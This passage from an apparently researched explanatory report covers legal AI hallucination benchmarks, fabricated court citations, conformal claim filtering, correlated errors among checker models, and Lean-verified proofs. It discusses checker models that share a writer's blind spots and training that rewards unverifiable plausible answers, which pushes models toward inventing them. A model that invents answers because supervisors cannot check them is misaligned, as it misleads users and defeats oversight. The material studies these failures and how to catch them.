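Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

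In spring 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval. They graded the responses by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader who hadn't seen the first grades agreed with them on 85% of 48 sampled responses.

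| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete responses. Ask Practical Law AI does worse than Lexis+ AI on this measure because it hallucinated about as rarely overall but gave far fewer complete answers. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's legal editors and often found nothing useful there.

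All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the study supports the claim that retrieval helps. But when they gave a direct answer, the two Westlaw tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its instructions told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. (An earlier study found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58–82% of legal questions, but it used different questions, so that range isn't a proper baseline here.)

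The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often after it had found relevant documents, so a better model would have helped it more than a better search engine. Its answers were also the longest, averaging about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors.

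The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates don't show how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work. With 202 questions, chance could shift each tool's rate by five or six percentage points. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

### Tests of newer tools

In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 questions from American law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the specialised tools were 78–81% accurate when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, was 80% accurate. The four products scored 74–78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation,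 and practising lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69%.

The specialised tools outscored ChatGPT mainly on sources, by an average of six points, so access to a legal database improved the citations more than the answers. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

These results look much better than those from 2024, when the best tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, but the two tests used different questions and grading rules. Vals AI also told the tools which body of law to search, which removed one source of error. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the published scores.

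Evidence about the newer products of these two companies comes mainly from complaints. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says the companies' AI tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that six months later, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that the errors still occur, but not how often.

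Researchers haven't found a satisfactory replacement for the old figures either. *Commit or Abstain?*, from October 2026, still cites the 17–33% range for commercial tools, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites one error in six. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for this kind of system.) Both figures describe products from spring 2024.

### The same models with and without web search

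Retrieval looks almost perfect on short factual questions. With web search, GPT-5 Thinking correctly answers 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, and about 3% of that test's reference answers are probably wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, in which models write long answers and cite a source for each factual claim.

The test has 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model asks a follow-up question. An automated judge then picks up to five claims from each answer and tries to find the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For example, one answer correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrongly described SimpleQA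 as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

For programming, the judge instead looks for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist, and the rate is the share of responses with at least one such error.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
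| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did no better on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming. Web access evidently doesn't ensure that a model finds and reads the right page.

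On research questions, search did reduce wrong references. Claude's references were wrong for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it, while GPT-5.2's rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that can't open a paper may find its title and summary but still invent its details.

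The judge checks each claim against the source the model cited, so a claim that fails this test may still be true. The rates therefore measure faithfulness to the cited source, and the share of false claims is probably lower. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human graders 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two human graders agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

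The rates also aren't comparable to those of Magesh and colleagues, who counted whole answers instead of single claims. Both models date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues found that more capable models generally hallucinated less, so current models may do better.

In long conversations, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers. The model then processes a false citation much like any other text in the prompt.

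### When the passages don't contain the answer

A careful system would abstain when its search fails, but retrieval can make abstaining less likely. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer them. The models abstained less often with retrieved passages than without any. When the passages were insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They also answered many of these questions correctly, presumably from what they had learned in training, so forcing them to abstain would have lost some correct answers.

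Developers can tell a model to abstain when the evidence is poor. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested such instructions on small models, giving them five passages for each question. In one condition the passages lacked the answer, and in another the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A review of this work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

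That difference makes sense because a model can detect that none of five passages mentions Mia Holdner's birthday, but if one gives a misprinted date, nothing in the passage reveals the mistake. To notice it, the model would need a second source or a correct memory of the date. An overruled case presents the same difficulty because its text doesn't change when a later court rejects it.

Many questions also have several parts, and the retrieved passages may cover only some of them. The tool should then answer those parts and decline the rest, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests this behavior. For example, a lawyer who asks for the rule in all 50 US states might get good sources for only 40. In the Vals AI study, Alexi answered a question of this kind with an incomplete summary from a secondary source.

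In that study, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its training anyway. Graders could give such answers partial credit. These answers disclose that the source is missing, but they are the kind that retrieval was supposed to replace.

Fan and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked models short questions about artworks and research papers. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was made up than when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A search that returns a page on a similar subject could also prompt one.

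### Fabricated citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case about an injury on a flight, two New York lawyers submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has tracked such cases since April 2025. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had grown to 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people who represent themselves.

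Each entry on the list is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court chose not to mention. A decision is one entry even if it involves several fakes. Law360 Canada, for example, found 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions. The total can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks the rate is small, "all things considered".

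The list also provides little information about legal research tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), written when the list had just over 400 entries, notes that the incidents came largely from consumer chatbots. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by the time Robert's article appeared. The latest figures could still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin credits better models and tools. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites research in which citation errors did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

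A change in the type of error might also explain part of the decline. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements. These are harder to detect than invented cases, because an opponent or a judge has to read the case to find them, while anyone with a database can check whether a case exists.

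### No source, no claim

Ordinary code can keep invented citations from reaching the user by looking up every citation in a database and deleting any sentence without a citation it can find there. This would have removed the invented decisions in *Mata*. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a service that could do the lookup. The service compares citations with more than 18 million in the non-profit's own database, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

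Under the rule, the code would also delete a less obvious kind of error. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a legal rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations later, leaving out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. The user then saw the outdated legal rule without the citation that would have shown where it came from.

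The guarantee is firm because it depends on the code and the database, not on what the model writes. But it covers only the existence of the cited document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could satisfy it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation. The answers about the fictional Judge Wilgarten and about abortion restrictions would both pass.

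A citator adds a second check that code can run, and Free Law Project is building a free one. To test whether AI could help, the project began with 149 Supreme Court opinions that the court later overruled. But a citator generally marks whole cases, so it can miss an error in a single sentence of a case that is otherwise good law.

Developers could go further and require an exact quotation for every claim, which code can check against the source. This would stop false quotations, but it would not have stopped Westlaw's error about Second Life. The court did write that participants would have full protection for their digital creations, when it was reporting what the defendant had announced.

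Stricter rules also reduce coverage. They delete true statements that lack a citation, and they make it harder to release conclusions that no single document states, such as Mia Holdner's birthday, which a model could work out from her cousin's. The code could allow a sentence to cite several documents, but it would then have to accept the model's inference unchecked or find some way to check it.

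*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists what a legal claim needs besides a real citation. The source must have authority in the relevant jurisdiction, court and period, fit the stage of the proceedings, still be valid, and support the claim. Code can look up some of these, such as the date and the court. When a real case doesn't support the point, the only remedy Hicks offers is to read the case carefully.

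## Checking each claim before it is released

Reading a source to see whether it supports a claim takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the check. A program splits an answer into short claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a threshold. This filter removes claims because they may be false, whereas the guardrail in Scientist AI would withhold an answer because releasing it might do harm. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to choose the threshold so that the filtered answers have a statistical guarantee of factuality.

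### Setting the threshold

Their method, conformal factuality, starts with n calibration questions:

1. The language model answers each question, and a program splits the answers into claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. People mark each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
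5. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of answers that may contain a false claim, and the brackets mean rounding up.

The chosen threshold is the k/n quantile of the n thresholds. The system applies it to every new answer and joins the claims that pass into a text.

Suppose an answer about Mia Holdner contains four claims. To score them, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and a program counts how many of them support each claim. "She was an architect" scores 5, "she worked in Graz" 4, "she won a prize in 1998" 2 and "she was born on 3 June" 1. If the last two are false, any threshold above 2 leaves no false claims in this answer. With 50 calibration questions and an α of 20%, k is ⌈51 × 0.8⌉ = 41, so the system uses the 41st lowest of the 50 thresholds.

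The proof is based on where a new question's own safe threshold ranks among the other 50. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places, so the chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is 41/51, or 80.4%. In general, the chance is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A stricter promise of 99% would require at least 99 questions, because with only 50, k would be 51 and there would be no 51st threshold to choose.

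### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, on average, at least the chosen share of answers contain no false claim. This guarantee depends on the human labels and on later questions being similar to the calibration questions. It holds even if the scores are random, but the filter then has to delete far more true claims.

The labels also determine which claims count as false. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, but their theory works with any reference. If the labellers accepted only claims that the training data state or imply, the result would be a statistical form of corpus-bound honesty.

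The guarantee holds only on average, so the true share of safe answers can vary by chance with the choice of calibration questions, and also between topics. With 50 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the share has a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points from one calibration set to another. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, identified the variation between topics as a main weakness of the original method. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, measured this variation on medical questions. With a target of 80%, the share of safe answers was 84% among those with a low risk of false claims, but only 73% among those with a high risk.

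As in conformal abstention, an empty answer counts as safe. If 80 of 100 answers contain no false claim but 40 of those are empty, then 20 of the 60 non-empty answers contain a false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend reporting how many answers are empty and measuring accuracy on the rest.

### How much of the answer survives

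Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in paid workers' labels from earlier studies. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points, from a little over 75%. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps produced a similar gain.

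The filter often removed the kind of detail that models tend to invent. It cut the date of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his career. It removed the whole biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the user saw a suggestion to try a search engine instead. When asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 calculated i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i. The filter deleted that step and the wrong total, which left the user to calculate that one power.

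Noh and colleagues found that the original method removed far more claims when they applied it to other data. On medical questions, it kept 6% of the claims at an 80% target, 2% at 90% and 1% at 95%. On biographies, it kept 2% at an 80% target, compared with about half in the original study, so the result must depend heavily on the answers and the scoring method. One weakness is that an answer's safe threshold depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. If more than a fifth of the calibration answers contain a false claim with a very high score, an 80% target requires a threshold above that score for every answer.

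Their own method combines scores from three language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It adds claims to the answer starting with the most probable, and stops when the product of their probabilities falls below a threshold calibrated separately for each group of questions. On the medical questions, it kept 71%, 50% and 30% of the claims at the three targets. This is a large improvement, but a user who wants 95% of answers to be free of false claims still loses 70% of the claims.

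Deleting claims can also leave an answer incomplete or incoherent, because later claims may depend on deleted ones. Developers often have a language model rewrite what is left, but Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues note that the rewrite can introduce new false claims (*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, 2026). Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text assumes that it doesn't. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating whole answers. Their system draws complete answers from the model and releases one only if the product of its claim scores passes the threshold. Otherwise it abstains. On biographies and mathematics, its answers were more useful than the filter's and had the same statistical guarantee.

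### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees require later questions to resemble the calibration questions. Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. The target was for 80% of answers to be safe, but only 65–77% were, depending on the group. They then resampled the calibration questions to look more like the hard ones, which raised the range to 75–84%. This repair needs a sample of the new questions, so it can't protect against a change the developer hasn't noticed.

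A change of model can have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims that GPT-4 had written and used it on answers from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, particularly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data restored the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

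Changing a model's settings can make its calibration inaccurate, even for the same kind of questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing their temperature (how random their word choices are) or their quantization (how precisely the computer stores their parameters). Calibration under the old settings substantially overstated how reliable the models were under the new ones. A developer would therefore have to label new answers after every such change, and whenever users begin to ask different questions.

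### The arithmetic of a writer and a checker

Many systems skip calibration and have a second model accept or reject each claim. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A checker that stops 90% of false claims and passes 95% of true ones releases 10 false claims and 855 true ones, so about 1.2% of the released claims are false. If the errors are independent, a report with 20 released claims has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.988²⁰) of containing at least one false claim.

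If the checker has some of the same blind spots as the writer, it may stop only half of the false claims:

| Checker | False share of released claims | Chance of at least one false claim in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Stops 90% of false claims | 1.2% | 21% |
| Stops 50% of false claims | 5.5% | 68% |

The checker would have to stop about 98% of false claims to reduce the risk for the whole report to 5%. Either checker deletes only 45 of the 900 true claims.

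A second checker helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts alone and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they will both accept 3.7%, and with a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing.

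### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

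In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, a task closer to claim checking. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong together. Some of these errors are open to dispute, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed widely about many of the items.

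Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same fixed claims. On average, a pair of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. For some pairs, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. That last share would be lower for a writer who is usually right, because the tests paired each claim with its opposite, which made half of the claims false.

Developers can also use opposite statements to find some errors that two models share, even without knowing which statement is true. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they are both wrong about one of them. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test can't detect the error.

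Choosing a checker from another company may help less than developers expect. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that estimate a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is generally a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

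Newer models also fail on some of the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model was marked wrong on 17 of them, so no vote among the models could score above 94.8%. The answer key may be wrong for some of those 17, in which case the true number of shared failures would be lower. The limit also applies only to systems that must choose one of the models' answers, not to a checker that can reject them all.

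Combining models is still worthwhile in some systems. Noh and colleagues found that the three models in their filter detected noticeably different sets of false claims, and that combining their scores let the filter keep more text. A checker can also avoid some shared errors by comparing a claim with a document instead of relying on its own memory, though it will still accept a claim that repeats a misprint in the document. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. If a claim has a formal proof, a program can check the proof by fixed rules, so it doesn't share the writer's blind spots.

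### When nobody can afford the check

All of these methods need someone or something that can tell true claims from false ones. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that training can't teach a model to be honest if the supervisor lacks the resources to check claims this way.

Mason and Anand give the example of asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one case the study exists and the model's answer is right, and in the other there is no such study and the model should abstain. If checking the answer takes an hour and the supervisor has five minutes, the supervisor sees the same plausible text in both cases and must give it the same reward. Training then changes the model in the same way in both, so it can't learn to answer in one and abstain in the other. Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to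 prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know", which pushes the model towards inventing answers.

Mason and Anand argue that retrieval doesn't solve the problem. The model might have documents that show whether the study exists, but the reward doesn't train it to use them, because the supervisor can't tell when it has done so. They argue that a chain of judges doesn't help either if each sees only the previous judge's report. They say their argument doesn't apply to systems in which a second judge goes back to the original answer and checks it more thoroughly.

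The argument depends on a demanding definition of honesty, under which a model must give the correct answer whenever one exists and abstain otherwise. A supervisor could instead reward abstaining more than making any claim that is too hard to check. The model would then learn to abstain in both worlds, so it would answer fewer questions but give no false answers. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of honesty, and corpus-bound honesty allows it too.

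Mason and Anand's computer-checked proof also treats the uncheckable claim in isolation, although a model learns from other questions that its supervisor can check. For example, the small model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics carried some of its calibration over to factual questions. The proof establishes only that the two worlds produce the same training updates. Mason and Anand argue informally from this that no training method could succeed, but their argument does not account for transfer from checkable questions.

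They also limit their claims to systems already in use, where a supervisor can do only limited checking of each answer. They write that people who label training data can take as long as they like on each example. But their theorem is about what a model can learn from rewards, so it applies best when those rewards come from quick judgments, such as user ratings. The problem is real in those cases, because feedback from someone who hasn't checked a claim contains no information about whether it is true.

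### Choosing which answers to check

Mason and Anand's remedy is to give the supervisor more than the text. From the model's next-token probabilities, a program can calculate the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If a whole date were one token, 365 equally likely birthdays for Mia Holdner would have an entropy of about 8.5 bits, while Einstein's birthday would have almost none. A supervisor with a limited budget could use the entropy to decide which answers to check.

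The researchers tested this with 200 questions, half of them answerable and half designed to make a model invent something, such as the findings of a fictional paper. They gave all of them to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Without checks, 75.8% of the responses were right, counting an abstention as right when a question had no answer. The researchers then checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses and replaced each invented answer they found with an abstention.

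| How the system chose what to check | Accuracy with 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Checking 10% of the responses, chosen by entropy, raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, so about 59 of every 100 checks corrected an error. Random checks would have corrected about 24. But even with 30% of the responses checked, nearly one in ten was still wrong. Choosing by length, which does not require access to the model's probabilities, did only 2.5 to 3.9 points worse than choosing by entropy.

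The models tended to report higher confidence in their made-up answers than in their correct ones, so choosing by their stated confidence would have been worse than choosing at random. These small models lacked the training in stating confidence that Wu and colleagues used, so the finding may not hold for models that have had it.

Entropy measures how settled the model's choice of words is, not whether they are true. A misprinted birthday that appears in many sources would have low entropy. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones because a model can easily write something that looks like a reference, so the researchers added the lookup. The paper also contradicts itself about other inventions, describing their entropy as high in one figure and as lower than that of real answers in another. Before relying on entropy, a developer would need to test whether it is higher or lower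 for invented answers, for each model and type of question.

The remedy also requires access to the probabilities. Mason and Anand report that early commercial models gave them to users, but the leading models now typically give only text. For those models, only the company that runs them can use entropy to choose what to check.

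## Mathematical proofs checked by a separate program

Finding out whether a study supports a claim can take a person an hour. A formal mathematical proof takes much less time to check, because a computer can go through every step by fixed rules. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) reports that one program checks the whole of mathlib, the main library of Lean, in about 100 seconds. Lean is a programming language de Moura created for writing mathematics. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

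A system that releases a mathematical statement only after such a check asserts only what follows from its accepted statements. The family program likewise asserted only what followed from its twelve facts.

### What the kernel checks

In that family, Ada was born before Clara, and Clara before Greta. A Lean theorem about their years of birth takes two lines, including its proof:

```
theorem older (ada clara greta : Nat) (h₁ : ada < clara) (h₂ : clara < greta) :
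    ada < greta := Nat.lt_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first line introduces the three years as natural numbers and names two assumptions, h₁ and h₂. The second line states the conclusion and, after `:=`, gives the proof. The proof applies a library theorem, `Nat.lt_trans`, which turns a proof of a < b and a proof of b < c into a proof of a < c.

Lean would reject the proof `Nat.lt_trans h₂ h₁` even though the conclusion is true. The year that ends the first inequality must begin the second, but h₂ ends with Greta's year and h₁ begins with Ada's. Lean would also reject any attempt to prove from the twelve facts that Greta was born before Ida, so a system that releases only proved statements has to abstain on that question.

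Lean stores a finished proof as an object built from such applications, and a small program called the kernel checks that the parts fit together. The rest of Lean helps people and models write proofs. It can be large and contain bugs without much harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

Every proof rests on the rules of Lean's logic and on axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is too. Few mathematicians doubt that basis, so it can serve as agreed ground truth.

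### Proposing, failing and trying again

A model can use Lean's feedback to correct its proposed proofs. It might first submit the proof with h₂ and h₁ in the wrong order. Lean returns an error message showing the statement required and the one supplied. The model then swaps h₁ and h₂, and the kernel accepts the proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that goes through this loop one step at a time. A neural network receives the statement still to be proved and proposes possible next steps. Lean carries out each one and returns either an error or what remains to be proved. A search program follows the most promising branches until the proof is complete or time runs out.

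Lean's checks also provide the training reward. A language model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes. Lean, rather than a human, graded the proofs, so the network couldn't earn a reward for a proof that merely looked right. Translation errors did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems.

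Experts translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking days on some of them, but found no complete proof of the other two.

### Two proofs from autumn 2026

On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture is roughly that extreme focusing lasts only briefly, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof by 19 October, so Lean had checked it before most specialists could begin to read it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

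The other proof settles the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. The conjecture can be explained with a dial that always reads between 0 and 1 and is wired to a huge number of on-off switches. The dial's reading is a sum of contributions, each depending on at most d switches. According to the conjecture, if the reading varies appreciably, at least one switch must have a noticeable influence on it, however many switches there are. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

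In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes running a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean also accepted the final version.

Four specialists, who had proved a special case that August, also read the proof and wrote an explanation of it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives the Lean check and the experts' reading as two reasons to believe the proof, but admits to not yet understanding it. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that two mathematicians withdrew an earlier proof, which had no Lean check, after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. The kernel would have rejected a formal version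 with that flaw.

Neither model had to be honest for these theorems to be reliable. Even if a model bluffed throughout its drafts, the kernel would reject every proof with a false step. The guarantee that the formal statement follows from the axioms therefore comes from the kernel.

Requiring a checked proof limits how many problems a system can answer. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's large release of 6 October contained 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, so the model produced nothing publishable on more than 90% of them. Only 42% of the results (about 156) had a complete Lean proof, which is 4% of the problems. More computing time might settle others, but no time limit is long enough to prove every provable statement.

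The release also shows how useful the Lean check is. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. None of the three had a Lean version.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The kernel would at least reject any attempted proof of it.

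A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a checker can accept a proof of it. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one for the Goldbach conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair was a real solution only for 6.

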